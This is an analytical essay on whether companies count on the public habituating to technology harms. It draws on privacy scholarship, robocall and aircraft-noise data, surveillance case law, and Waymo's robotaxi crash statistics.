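# Deploying technology in the expectation that the public will get used to its harms

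## What it means to rely on the public getting used to harm

New technologies often cause harms such as injuries, lost privacy, noise and fraud. Protest tends to be loudest around the launch and to fade afterwards. Some critics of the technology industry think that firms count on this. On their account, a company need not answer the objections to a product, because it can keep selling until people have grown familiar with the harm and stopped objecting. Defenders of the industry think protest fades because customers have found out what the product is good for, learned to handle it or watched it get safer, and so have less to complain about.

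In *Two AI Truths and a Lie* (2024), Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, states the critics' view as it applies to artificial intelligence: "We will get used to it." He calls the repeated sequence of launch, protest, reassurance, familiarity and further launch the normalization cycle. "Getting used to it" can mean no longer minding a harm, minding it but having given up, or deciding that the product is worth it. People in all three groups will be quiet, so telling them apart requires consistent terms and some way of measuring.

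### The vocabulary

*Habituation* is the weakening of people's reaction to a harm through repeated exposure, when the harm itself has not shrunk. Someone who moves in beside a railway line stops noticing the trains after a few weeks, though they are as loud as before. The term comes from research on learning. The review *Habituation to pain* gives the standard definition from 2009, which is a decline in response under repeated stimulation, excluding declines that come only from tired senses or muscles. *Learning in Plants* adds that responses habituate faster to weak stimuli than to strong ones, and faster to frequent stimuli than to rare ones. The response returns after a long pause or a strong new stimulus. Psychologists and biologists established these findings in individual organisms, not in publics, so they can only suggest hypotheses about protest.

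*Normalization* is the social result, in which the public, the press, courts or regulators come to treat a harm as ordinary. In a town with many bicycle thefts, for example, the newspaper stops reporting them and the police give victims a reference number for their insurer instead of looking for the bicycle. Each new victim may still be furious, since a harm can become normal for institutions even when some people have not habituated to it.

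*Resignation* is the state of still objecting to a harm but no longer acting against it, because one thinks it cannot be changed. A commuter who hates the late trains but stopped writing to the operator after the third form letter is resigned. Draper and Turow, in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, describe people who want control over the information companies hold about them but feel unable to get it. They regard giving up as a rational response to consumer surveillance. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (2026) sorts the attitudes in discussions of healthcare AI into exploratory, cautious, skeptical and resigned. The resigned contributors saw adoption as inevitable and largely outside the control of patients and practitioners. The study's category is somewhat wider than the definition here, since it also includes people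 who had no objection to give up on because they thought the systems were not yet capable enough to cause much trouble.

*Adaptation* is acceptance that grows for good reason, because people learn the benefits, take precautions or see the harm decrease. For example, a family with a new wood stove worries about burns until it puts a guard around the stove. Hartzog concedes that this happens with technology. People once found caller ID, turn-by-turn GPS directions and Facebook's News Feed "creepy", and many came to love them. He objects only to treating acceptance as proof that a practice is harmless.

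Sometimes a product stays in use even though nobody's feelings about it have changed. *Lock-in* occurs when daily life depends so heavily on a technology that removing or changing it becomes impractical. A parent whose child's school sends every notice through one messaging app cannot leave the app, even if they dislike it. Hartzog quotes the legal scholar Ryan Calo on the problem this creates for lawmakers, who may misjudge a technology's effects if they act early and will face a public that relies on it if they act late.

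The last term is the *baseline*, the level of harm that people or institutions use to judge whether things are getting worse. A shopper who remembers last year's coffee price sees a small rise, while one who remembers the price ten years ago sees that it has doubled. Baselines can move quickly. *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception* (Moore, Obradovich and colleagues, 2019) estimated that Americans judge whether the weather is unusual by comparing it with the weather of two to eight years earlier.

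### Expecting, relying, causing

The accusation against firms contains three claims. Suppose a landlord is about to start noisy building work. She may *expect* the tenants to stop complaining by the second week. She *relies* on this if that expectation affected her decision, so that she would have hired a quieter, more expensive contractor had she thought the complaints would continue. She *acts to make the complaints fade* if she starts with half an hour of drilling a day and gradually increases it, or if she sets up a complaints line that nobody answers.

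Expecting objections to fade is the easiest of the three to prove and the least damning. A firm that sincerely believes its product is safe also expects protest to die down, and the makers of caller ID would have been right to expect this. To show that a firm relied on objections fading, one needs a forecast, a memo or testimony showing that it foresaw a harm and went ahead partly because it thought the objections would not last. To show that a firm caused the fading, one needs evidence of what it did and evidence that this made the objections fade.

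Hartzog does not separate the three in his essay. He writes that companies calm the critics and then carry on, "slowly habituating everyone to their exposure". That wording fits a firm that planned this and a firm that simply kept selling equally well. Draper and Turow commit more clearly to the claim about causing, arguing that routine corporate practices encourage people's sense of helplessness. But they describe firms as cultivating resignation. If they are right, the public has not become used to the harms, and a regulator or a rival could still take up its objections.

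A harmful launch is not by itself evidence that a firm was relying on the public to get used to the harm, because the people inside the firm may have stopped seeing the danger. The sociologist Diane Vaughan found this in the records of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she had expected to find that managers knowingly broke the rules. Instead, she found that NASA had followed its own procedures and had come to accept a known fault in the rubber seals of the booster rockets because the shuttle kept returning safely. She used the term *normalization of deviance* for the process by which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own safety rules as normal because nothing has yet gone wrong.

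Normalization of deviance happens inside an organisation, while habituation happens to the public. NASA's engineers and managers had documents on the damaged seals for years, but the public knew little about the seals and had no chance to get used to them. An organisation drifts because the harm has not happened yet, whereas the public gets used to a harm that keeps happening. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Vaughan's account with the "amoral calculator" model, in which decision-makers weigh the consequences of breaking a safety norm and choose to break it. To claim that a firm relies on public habituation is to claim that it made this kind of calculation. If normalization of deviance explains a launch just as well, the claim needs further evidence, such as a document in which somebody did the calculation.

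A company can rely on the public getting used to a technology's harms while its own managers stop seeing the risk. Those managers are convincing when they reassure the public. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, passes on Johann Rehberger's argument that firms building on language models have begun to mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. A firm that made this mistake would sincerely expect complaints to fade.

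### The reaction rate

On the public's side the quantity to watch is the amount of objection per unit of harm:

reaction rate = objection ÷ harm

Objection can mean complaints, press coverage, lawsuits or enforcement actions, and harm can mean injuries, unwanted calls or other damage the product causes. Evidence that the public has got used to a harm has to show that the rate of objection fell while the harm and the public's awareness of it held steady, because a fall in complaints alone shows very little.

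In an invented example, a company puts delivery robots on a city's pavements, and they injure 100 people a month. In the first months, residents send the council 2,000 complaints a month. Two years later they send 500 a month, though the robots still injure 100 people a month. The reaction rate has fallen from 20 complaints per injury to 5. The table, whose numbers are all invented, compares this history with four others that also end in 500 complaints a month.

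| What happened | Injuries a month | Complaints a month | Reaction rate | Residents who know of the injuries | Of those, share who call them unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 80% | 60% |
| Habituation | 100 | 500 | 5 | 80% | 15% |
| Fewer injuries | 25 | 500 | 20 | 80% | 60% |
| Newly noticed benefits | 100 | 500 | 5 | 80% | 15% |
| Resignation | 100 | 500 | 5 | 80% | 60% |
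| News attention moved elsewhere | 100 | 500 | 5 | 20% | 60% |

If the company fitted better sensors and injuries fell to 25, complaints would fall in proportion because people would react to each injury as before. The ratio of complaints to injuries would not change, which is enough to show that people had not got used to the harm. If newspapers stopped covering the injuries, the ratio would drop, but only because a quarter as many residents would know about them. Those who knew would complain as often as ever. This is why the test requires awareness to stay steady.

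Checking that injuries and public awareness have held steady does not rule out resignation. The complaint rate can fall while residents stay as angry as they were at launch, because they have learned that the council does not reply. Only asking them directly would show this.

Newly noticed benefits are even harder to tell apart from habituation, because that row of the table matches habituation in every column. If housebound residents had started getting their medicines by robot, and most people had decided that this justified the injuries, they would tell a pollster the same thing that habituated residents would. One way to separate the two explanations is to look at who stopped complaining. If the benefits explain the fall in complaints, it should be concentrated among people who use the robots or know someone who does. Habituation should also reduce complaints from residents who get nothing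 from the robots. The laboratory findings suggest another test, which is to take the robots off the streets for a year. When they return, a habituated public should start complaining again, whereas a public that had weighed the benefits mostly should not.

The ratio of complaints to injuries can also fall when the number of complaints doesn't. If injuries rose from 100 to 400 a month and complaints stayed at 2,000, a count of complaints would show no drop in protest, but the ratio would fall from 20 to 5.

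None of this settles how many complaints per injury would be right. A defender of the company can reply, often plausibly, that 20 was unusually high because people were alarmed by an unfamiliar machine, and that the same injury would draw 5 if a cyclist had caused it. Answering that reply requires looking at how people treat similar harms from older sources, but people may have stopped noticing those harms long ago.

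### Three measured cases

Moore and colleagues came close to running the full test, though the harm they studied was unusual weather rather than a product. They took 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016 and counted how many mentioned the weather, by county and week. Unusually cold or hot weeks drew more comment, but in counties where the same cold anomaly had recurred for more than five years, the extra comment was gone. To find out whether people had adapted, the researchers measured the mood of posts that did *not* mention the weather. It was as low in the unusual weeks as before, even after five to ten years of exposure. The paper calls this loss of comment without a recovery in mood "social normalization"; under the definitions used here it is habituation. Resignation is a less likely explanation than usual in this case, since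 hardly anyone posts about a cold week in the hope of changing it. For the same reason, remarks about the weather are only loosely comparable to complaints about a product.

American robocalls, the automated phone calls that mostly carry sales pitches and fraud, at first seem a clearer example of the public getting used to a harm. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, received about five million reports of unwanted calls in fiscal 2021 and a little over 2.6 million in fiscal 2025. YouMail, a call-blocking company, counted 50.5 billion robocalls in 2021 (NCLC, 2022) and 52.5 billion in 2025 (SecureWorld, *52.5B Robocalls in 2025*). Complaints therefore fell from about 99 per million robocalls to about 50. In its announcement, the FTC treated the drop in complaints as a drop in calls, writing that "unwanted calls remain about 48% lower".

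The rate halved, but the reason is much less clear. YouMail's totals include calls that people want. *Ringing in Our Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) looked only at scam and telemarketing calls, which declined until late 2023 and then climbed, from 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion in 2025, a six-year high. So the harm, measured in calls, had not shrunk. However, phone companies can now block or label a suspect call before it rings, and calls that nobody hears do no harm. Scammers also moved to text messages, whose volume nearly tripled between 2021 and 2024. There are also signs of resignation: 68% of American adults think the federal government does a poor job of curbing online scams, and about three-quarters of the victims who lost money did not go to the police. Complaints rose again in fiscal 2025 as the calls increased, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that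 the public had got used to them. On these figures, resignation and call-blocking explain the fall at least as well as habituation does.

People can also become more annoyed by a harm over time. For decades US regulators estimated annoyance at aircraft noise from the Schultz curve, a graph based on surveys from the 1970s. For its *Neighborhood Environmental Survey*, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked more than 10,000 people near 20 airports how much various things bothered them at home, listing aircraft among thirteen items to hide the survey's purpose. At an average noise level of 65 decibels, between 60.1% and 70.9% of residents were highly annoyed, against 12.3% in the 1992 version of the curve, according to Kaplan Kirsch's *FAA releases long awaited study on noise annoyance* (2021). Fewer people now live with that much noise, according to MAA's *Community Annoyance has Increased*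 (2024), a slide from Maryland's aviation administration, but those who do are much more likely to be highly annoyed. Some of the gap probably comes from method, because the old curve described transport noise in general, and aircraft annoy people more than road traffic or trains at the same level. But a fivefold increase is hard to explain by method alone, and habituation predicts that annoyance would have fallen after some forty years of living with the noise.

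## Theories of how acceptance follows deployment

People near airports grew more annoyed by aircraft over forty years, so a company can't assume that the public will get used to a nuisance with time. Anyone who thinks firms profit from habituation has to explain when habituation happens and how firms gain from it. The most developed explanations come from scholars of privacy and surveillance, an area where new products keep appearing and each one usually does little harm.

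### Cycles of intrusion and retreat

Shoshana Zuboff, an emerita professor at Harvard Business School, uses the term *surveillance capitalism* for businesses that collect data on what people do and sell predictions of what they will do next. Her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) describes a four-stage cycle by which such businesses get data that nobody offered them. In the first stage, incursion, the company takes the data without asking and continues until somebody resists. In the second, habituation, the practice spreads and outrage fades during the years that lawsuits and official inquiries take. In the third, adaptation, the company makes visible but superficial changes if a court or regulator demands them. Zuboff's "adaptation" is by the company, whereas elsewhere in this report the word means well-founded acceptance by the public. In the fourth, redirection, the company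 resumes collecting data under a new description or through a new product that appears to comply.

Google Street View is one of her main examples. In 2007 Google began publishing photographs taken by cars driving through city streets, and people complained about seeing their faces, number plates and front doors online. In 2010, after German data protection officials asked what else the cars recorded, Google admitted that they had captured traffic from unencrypted home Wi-Fi networks, including pieces of emails. The company called this a mistake and blamed one engineer's code, whereas Current Affairs' *Putting the ‘Capitalism’ in ‘Surveillance Capitalism’* (2021) calls it covert theft. The US communications regulator found that the engineer had told colleagues what the code did, and fined Google $25,000 for impeding its inquiry. Thirty-eight states settled with the company for $7 million in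 2013. By then Google had blurred the faces, appointed a director of privacy and stopped the cars from collecting Wi-Fi data. It continued the photography and extended it to footpaths and the insides of shops.

The sequence fits Zuboff's outline, but the case is weaker evidence of habituation than it looks. People could get used to the photographs, which they could see, but not to the Wi-Fi capture, which Google kept up for about three years without their knowledge and ended once it became public. A defender of Google could add that people found the surviving part, the photographs, useful, for instance to see what a hotel looks like before booking it. The size of the penalties also suggests a simpler explanation of Google's conduct. Together they came to little more than an hour of its 2012 revenue, and a firm that expects fines of that size can afford to go ahead whether or not people get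 used to what it does.

Zuboff's second stage also covers more than habituation. She describes people getting used to an incursion through some mixture of agreement, helplessness and resignation, which have different consequences for a firm. Zuboff notes in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action* that dozens of surveys since 2008 have found substantial majorities in the United States and the European Union rejecting the practices she describes. Part of her explanation for how the companies "get away with it" despite these objections is that people have come to depend on them. She built the theory largely on Google, whose practices were the primary lens of her earlier article *Big other*.

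Hartzog's normalization cycle places more emphasis on the public and on repetition. After the protest and the reassurance, lawmakers may add a procedural requirement such as an impact assessment. A few people hold out, but most eventually use the product, as they did with the smartphone. People are then more permissive when the next product launches. His example is doorbell cameras, which at first showed the area right in front of the door. Manufacturers have since added facial recognition, and he cites a camera with a range of a mile and a half.

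If the cycle works as he describes, a second product of the same kind should meet less resistance than the first. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, give camera glasses as an example. After 2013, Google Glass drew such a backlash that people called its wearers "Glassholes", and Google retreated to selling it to businesses. When Meta and Ray-Ban brought out camera glasses in 2021, the reception was much friendlier, which they take as a sign that norms had shifted. They may be right, but Google Glass cost $1,500 and looked like laboratory equipment, while the Ray-Bans started at $299 and looked like ordinary sunglasses. Many of the people filmed with the Ray-Bans would not have known the glasses had a camera. In terms of the reaction rate, awareness differed between the two products, so the comparison can't show that people minded less.

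Hartzog's version of the cycle is also hard to refute. He predicts that people will become accustomed to new invasions "or at least will develop a begrudging and fatalistic acceptance of them", so both habituation and resignation would confirm it. Only a protest that lasted or forced a product off the market for good would count against it.

### How a common thing comes to seem a good one

Neither cycle explains what happens in people's minds. Selinger and Rhee (2021) try to explain this in *Normalizing Surveillance* by distinguishing two processes. In *unexceptional habituation*, people encounter a surveillance system so often that they stop thinking about it. In *favorably disposed normalization*, living with the system leads them to see it as acceptable or even desirable.

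The second process needs a separate explanation, because ceasing to notice something doesn't make people approve of it. The argument starts from experiments by Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe, who found that people's sense of what is normal combines how common a thing is with how good they think it is. Making something more common can therefore make it seem more acceptable. People also feel more comfortable with things they consider normal, even things they believe are wrong. Hartzog and colleagues give the example of two Facebook users who both consider the site unethical. The one who thinks using it is normal feels less bad about it and so has less reason to quit, though their moral opinion of the site hasn't changed.

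Rationalization can also lead people to accept a technology after it is deployed. People like to see themselves as sensible and in control, and someone who stays on a platform they distrust can ease the discomfort by deciding the platform is fine. Nathanael Fast and Arthur Jago, two management scholars whom Hartzog and colleagues discuss, think this is especially easy with privacy. Users keep hearing that privacy is dead, so they can tell themselves they may as well enjoy the services they get in exchange for their data.

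Favorably disposed normalization produces sincere approval, so researchers could not distinguish it from adaptation with a survey. Selinger and Rhee regard approval that comes from mere exposure as a belief people hold for no reason or no good reason.

Following other people is a reasonable way to judge harms that appear quickly and fall on the people who chose the product. If half a street has had doorbell cameras for five years and nothing terrible has happened, a newcomer who worries less about them is learning from the neighbours' experience. Following others works badly when the harm is slow, or when it falls on people who did not choose the product, such as the postman who appears on every camera in the street.

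There is little direct evidence for the second process. Selinger and Rhee wrote that results in moral psychology support the view that widespread surveillance "typically will" dispose people favorably towards it. *Privacy Nicks*, a later paper by Selinger and co-authors, was more careful. It acknowledged open questions about whether the process exists, how common it is and how far it carries over from one setting to another, and said that the ideal studies would follow the same people for years. It also argued that lawmakers should not wait for such studies, because the process might have gone too far by the time the results came in. This argument for precaution does not require the effect to have been demonstrated. Experiments on repeated exposure provide only indirect evidence, because few of them concern surveillance.

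### The legal ratchet

Public attitudes matter more in privacy than in most areas, because American law uses them as a legal standard. In *Katz v. United States* (1967) the Supreme Court held that police needed a warrant to listen in on a man in a closed telephone booth. Under the test that judges took from the case, courts consider whether a person actually expected privacy and whether society would recognise that expectation as reasonable. According to Hartzog and colleagues, the test has since spread from police searches to private lawsuits and many statutes.

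They argue that the law protects what people reasonably expect to keep private, and that people expect less privacy the more surveillance they meet. Surveillance therefore lowers the legal protection against further surveillance, and they conclude that the law will permit whatever the public can be conditioned to tolerate. The process is a ratchet, because courts measure each loss of privacy from the level left by the previous one.

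They call the small steps *privacy nicks*, which are deployments of technology that make more information about people known or used but carry little risk of immediate harm. A *privacy chop* carries a significant, immediate and unreasonable risk. Their example of a chop is Clearview AI, a company that copied more than three billion photographs of faces from the internet so that police could identify strangers. When the *New York Times* revealed this in January 2020, technology companies threatened Clearview with legal action, and Canada's privacy commissioner later called the practice illegal. Amazon's Ring doorbells spread gradually and met no comparable opposition, though they too eventually gave police access to a great deal of footage.

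Three Ring products also illustrate the argument. The doorbell put a fixed camera on the front of a house. At an event in 2020, Amazon announced the Always Home Cam, a small drone that flies around indoors and films, and a dashboard camera that records traffic stops when the driver tells it to. Hartzog and colleagues suspect the drone was meant to make the public comfortable with cameras that move. They infer this from the product range, with no internal document to support it, so it remains a guess about Amazon's intentions.

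The ratchet does not depend on Amazon's intentions, though, as some invented numbers show. Suppose each product adds 8 points of exposure, and a court will stop a product only if it raises exposure more than 10 points above what people are used to. Suppose also that people get fully used to the current level between launches.

| Launch | Exposure after launch | Level people are used to | Increase the court sees | Result |
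|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doorbell camera | 8 | 0 | 8 | Allowed |
| Indoor drone | 16 | 8 | 8 | Allowed |
| Car camera | 24 | 16 | 8 | Allowed |
| All three at once | 24 | 0 | 24 | Stopped |

The public ends up with 24 points of exposure, which the court would have refused if anyone had asked for them all at once. Hartzog and colleagues make the same point with a thought experiment in which American cities install street cameras and facial recognition on the same day.

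The ratchet works only if expectations fall quickly compared with the pace of launches, and nobody has measured how quickly they fall. If people had got used to only half of the exposure from the doorbell, they would be used to a level of 4 when the drone arrived at 16, and the court would see an increase of 12 and stop the drone. The ratchet also fails if the court compares each product with the level before the doorbell, or if a law sets a fixed limit whatever people expect. The three authors favour limits of that kind, including outright bans on the most dangerous practices.

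In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court came close to making a technology's spread a legal reason to allow its intrusions. Police had used a thermal imager from outside a house to detect signs of marijuana growing, and the Court held that this required a warrant, partly because the device was not "in general public use". Justice Stevens argued in dissent that this criterion was perverse, because the threat to privacy grows as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. On the majority's reasoning, a company that sells enough imagers to homeowners could weaken everyone's protection against the police, including people who never bought one.

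Yet the Court does not always treat widespread use of a technology as decisive. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) it required a warrant for phone company records of a customer's movements, even though almost every adult carried a phone by then. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that judges regularly tighten the rules when new tools give the police too much power, to restore the earlier balance. Hartzog and colleagues reply that such adjustment cannot succeed under current law, because it catches large intrusions but misses small ones.

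Judges can also read "reasonable" as a moral standard instead of a forecast. *Privacy Nicks* discusses Winston Smith, the hero of Orwell's *1984*, who keeps a diary knowing that the police will probably find it. He can't predict that he will have privacy, but he is still entitled to it. A court that protected what people are entitled to would not lower its protection because they had lost hope. *Privacy Nicks* criticizes American courts for mostly not using the word this way.

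According to the ratchet theory, emergencies would be the quickest way to build acceptance, and the pandemic tested this. Sundquist (2023), in *Surveillance Normalization*, warned that Covid tracking could habituate the public to government surveillance in general, with the heaviest consequences for racial minorities, whom the police already watch more closely. *Privacy Nicks* cites a complaint from April 2022 that Canada had not set a date for shutting down its exposure-notification app. The government retired it that June. One app is little evidence about public attitudes, but it shows that a measure introduced in an emergency can end with the emergency.

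### Acceptance with good reasons

Defenders of new technology draw a different lesson from some of the same history. When Kodak began selling cheap portable cameras in 1888, many people thought them an outrage, and in 1890 the lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued for a legal right to privacy partly because of instantaneous photography. Hartzog and colleagues mention the camera as a tool that people once resisted as fit for snoops and now carry in their pockets. Adam Thierer, then a researcher at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, saw a society learning to handle a useful machine, as people bought cameras, worked out manners for using them, and got laws against the worst abuses.

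Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) argues that people should be free to try new technologies by default, unless someone can make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. He observes a recurring sequence of resistance, gradual adaptation and assimilation. In his view, the adaptation is real learning that no regulator could have done in advance, because nobody knows which fears are justified until people have used the technology. The harm caused by caution is also easier to overlook than an injury from a product, because nobody complains about the lack of a product that a regulator prevented.

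This argument is strong where harm shows up quickly, can be undone and falls on the person doing the learning. Camera phones only partly meet these conditions. They made it easy to publish intimate pictures of people without their consent, and the victims had little legal recourse until campaigners won new laws. Thierer could fairly call those laws an example of adaptation, but the harm that led to them fell on the people whose pictures had already circulated.

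In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), Amy Orben, a psychologist at Cambridge, describes how public alarm about a technology moves to a newer one before scientists have reached a conclusion about the first. Politicians turn to scientists for answers, but the scientists start almost from scratch because they have no general theory to apply. The paper begins with an American paediatrician who reported in 1941 that more than half of the children she had studied were addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. People later had similar fears about television, video games and social media.

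Orben argues that research comes too late to tell which of these fears are justified, though people often cite her work as if it showed that none are. If she is right, protest about radio faded because people had started worrying about television, not because they had got used to a harm or established that there was none. Neither side could then use the end of a panic as evidence of whether it was justified.

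The best-known statement of the adaptation view for artificial intelligence is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. "Normal" here means that AI resembles electricity or the internet, not that its harms deserve acceptance. They distinguish between inventing a method, using it in products, and the much slower process of organisations rebuilding their work around it. They expect people and institutions to have time to notice harms and respond, because that last process takes years or decades, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

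How much time there is depends on how a product reaches people. Hartzog and colleagues point out that a company can now change a service for billions of users overnight, whereas people had to go out and buy the first iPhone. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that access to a tool is different from reliance on it. That seems right for hospitals and power stations, but it is less reassuring about a harm such as a new way of copying someone's voice, which people can use without reorganising anything.

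Hartzog does not take acceptance as a sign that a technology is harmless, even though people came to love caller ID and other features they once feared. He argues that many losses of privacy are each too small for the law to recognise as a harm, so they can add up without anyone ever having a case they could win. He also argues that if familiarity changes people's opinions without their noticing, the public never really deliberates about a product before it becomes entrenched.

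The first reason is sound whatever one thinks of the psychology. The second is only as good as the evidence for the processes that Selinger and Rhee describe. Neither the original fuss over caller ID nor the public's later acceptance of it showed whether it was harmful, so someone has to measure the harm.

### Giving up and being unable to leave

Draper and Turow think the public's attitude has changed much less than its behaviour. In a 2015 survey by Turow, Michael Hennessy and Draper, *The Tradeoff Fallacy*, 58% of Americans agreed both that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them and that they had come to accept having little. A company that looked only at their clicks would conclude that they were content.

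In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow list the practices that they think encourage resignation. Companies placate users with controls that do less than they seem to, divert them from the settings that matter, and write in jargon. They also use misleading names. The best example is "privacy policy", which leads many people to assume the company has promised not to share their data, when the document may explain how it does so. Each time users try and fail to find out what is going on, they have more reason not to try again.

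Companies do use these practices, which would plausibly cause resignation, and they earn as much from a resigned customer as from a happy one. But the article does not compare users who encountered the practices with similar users who did not, so it establishes more about what companies do than about how much resignation they cause. Some resignation would exist anyway, because people cannot keep track of hundreds of companies even when all of them write clearly.

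Lock-in does not require anyone to change their mind. The problem Calo described, of acting either too early to know the harm or too late to change the technology cheaply, is named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who set it out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge recalled that a British royal commission on the motor car in the 1900s considered dust from unsurfaced roads the most serious problem. Its judgment was understandable, since dust was the harm the commissioners could see and do something about. Hartzog reports that some scholars call Collingridge's problem the avocado problem, because an avocado is unripe for days and then suddenly too ripe.

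Zuboff describes a domestic version, the Nest thermostat, which sends data about a household to Google. Two researchers at the University of London calculated that a buyer would have to review nearly a thousand contracts to understand the terms for the thermostat and all the devices and apps it can connect to. Owners who refused Nest's terms would stop getting the updates that keep the thermostat reliable, and their pipes could freeze in winter.

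Collingridge's remedy was to prefer technologies that people can correct cheaply once they discover a mistake. Thierer's argument for trial and error also holds only while errors can still be corrected. A company, however, gains from reaching the stage at which correction is expensive, so it has a motive to launch early and spread its technology fast even if it has no view on whether the public will stop minding.

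### How to tell the theories apart

All these theories predict that protest will fade, but they make different predictions about what happens if something changes afterwards. For example, new publicity might draw attention back to the harm without changing its size, or people might get an easy way to avoid the harm, such as a button that stops the data collection but leaves the rest of the product working.

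Apple ran something like the second test in April 2021, when it began requiring iPhone apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Tracking had been routine for more than a decade, so if people had grown used to it, most should have agreed. The analytics firm Flurry found that only a minority did, and Meta told investors that the change would cost it about $10 billion in 2022. People's earlier acceptance of tracking therefore looks much more like resignation or lock-in than contentment. Still, refusing took one tap and had no visible downside for the user, so the refusals do not show that people minded very much.

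Resignation and lock-in are difficult to separate by this method because both resigned and locked-in people will take a good way out. But if a way out already exists and nobody uses it, resigned people should respond to news that it works, while locked-in people will leave only when leaving becomes easier.

| Theory | If the press publicises the harm again | If people get a cheap exit |
|---|---|---|
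| Habituation (Zuboff's second stage, Hartzog's cycle) | Objection revives, then fades faster each time | Few take it unless something has just reminded them of the harm |
| Favorably disposed normalization (Selinger and Rhee) | Many defend the product because everyone uses it | Few leave until leaving becomes common |
| Legal ratchet (Hartzog and colleagues) | People may object, but courts still judge by current practice | Protection recovers only if enough people leave to change what is normal |
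| Adaptation (Thierer, Narayanan and Kapoor) | Little changes unless the news shows a greater harm than people knew of | Most users stay, and those who get little benefit leave |
| Recurring panics (Orben) | Worry returns, then moves to the next new technology | No clear prediction |
| Resignation (Draper and Turow) | People are angry but do little, unless they see that action works | Many leave once they believe the exit is real |
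| Lock-in (Collingridge) | People protest and keep using the product | Many leave if the exit removes the cost of switching |

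## What companies have said and written about public acceptance

The theories above mostly describe what happens to the public after a launch. Evidence that firms count on the public getting used to harms has to come from what their managers said and wrote. Most of the best-known statements show at most that a company expected objections to fade. A memo at Meta comes closest to showing that a company relied on this, but its author was counting on critics being busy, not on the public getting used to a harm.

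### A death caused by a robotaxi

In October 2025 Tekedra Mawakana, co-chief executive of the robotaxi company Waymo, took questions at a technology conference in San Francisco. According to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*, the journalist Kirsten Korosec asked her to imagine that self-driving cars had lowered the rate of road deaths, but that a Waymo was directly involved in a fatal crash. Korosec asked, "Will society accept a death potentially caused by a robot?" Mawakana replied, "I think that society will." She added that the challenge was making sure society held companies to a high enough safety standard.

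She also said that people at Waymo talk about "when" such a death will happen, not "whether", and plan for it. In her view, companies that are not open about their safety records have not earned the right to put their cars on the road. Futurism's *Waymo CEO Says Society Is Ready for One of Its Cars* also quotes her as saying, "We really worry as a company about those days."

This is evidence that Mawakana expected something closer to adaptation than to habituation. Korosec's question assumed that fewer people were dying, which is a good reason to accept a product. Mawakana also asked for things that a company relying on habituation would rather avoid, such as published crash data, which keep the public aware of the harm. Waymo may have the best figures in the industry, so disclosure may hurt its rivals more, but it still gives the public the data.

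Waymo relies on some kind of public acceptance. It is expanding to Houston, London and Singapore, and it would be unlikely to spend the money if it thought the first fatal mistake would close the company. Whether it is relying on people getting used to harm depends on whether robotaxis reduce deaths.

Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, by contrast expects people to judge robotaxis incident by incident, asking whether a human driver would have made the same mistake, whatever the overall safety figures show. The robotaxi programmes of Uber and Cruise support his forecast, since neither lasted long after one of its cars killed or badly injured a pedestrian.

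Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, but the known cases are a poor test of her prediction. In September 2025, a motorcycle struck a Waymo from behind as the Waymo was pulling into a car park. The impact threw the rider in front of another car, and the rider later died in hospital (Understanding AI, *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, 2026). In Dallas in August 2026, a car struck a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). A death plainly caused by Waymo's own software would be a harder case for the company.

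### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The 95% reduction means about three such crashes instead of about 58.

Independent researchers also found a large reduction. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, excluding scrapes too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. The institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes overall and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers had. The overall reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where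 there were few crashes, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The institute could not calculate this for other robotaxi companies because they do not publish their mileage, which gives some support to Mawakana's complaint about them.

The comparison with human drivers has weaknesses. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, said that Waymo had mostly driven on city streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Koopman noted that in California about half the mileage was in empty cars, which have no occupants to injure. Waymo reasonably replies that airbags go off even in empty cars, and crashes that set off an airbag were also down by 82%.

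None of this shows how many people robotaxis kill. When Zipper wrote, Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles and been in two fatal crashes, though Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either. That is one fatal crash per 64 million miles, while Americans drive about 80 million miles for each road death. Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at Berkeley, used this comparison to argue that the record was nothing to celebrate.

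Two crashes are too few to support that comparison. By the usual formula for rare events, they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from one fatal crash in about 18 million miles to one in about 520 million, so Waymo could be several times deadlier than human drivers or several times safer. The comparison is also biased against Waymo. When two ordinary cars collide and someone dies, the national rate is calculated using the miles of both cars, but Raifman counts the whole crash against Waymo even if the other driver caused it.

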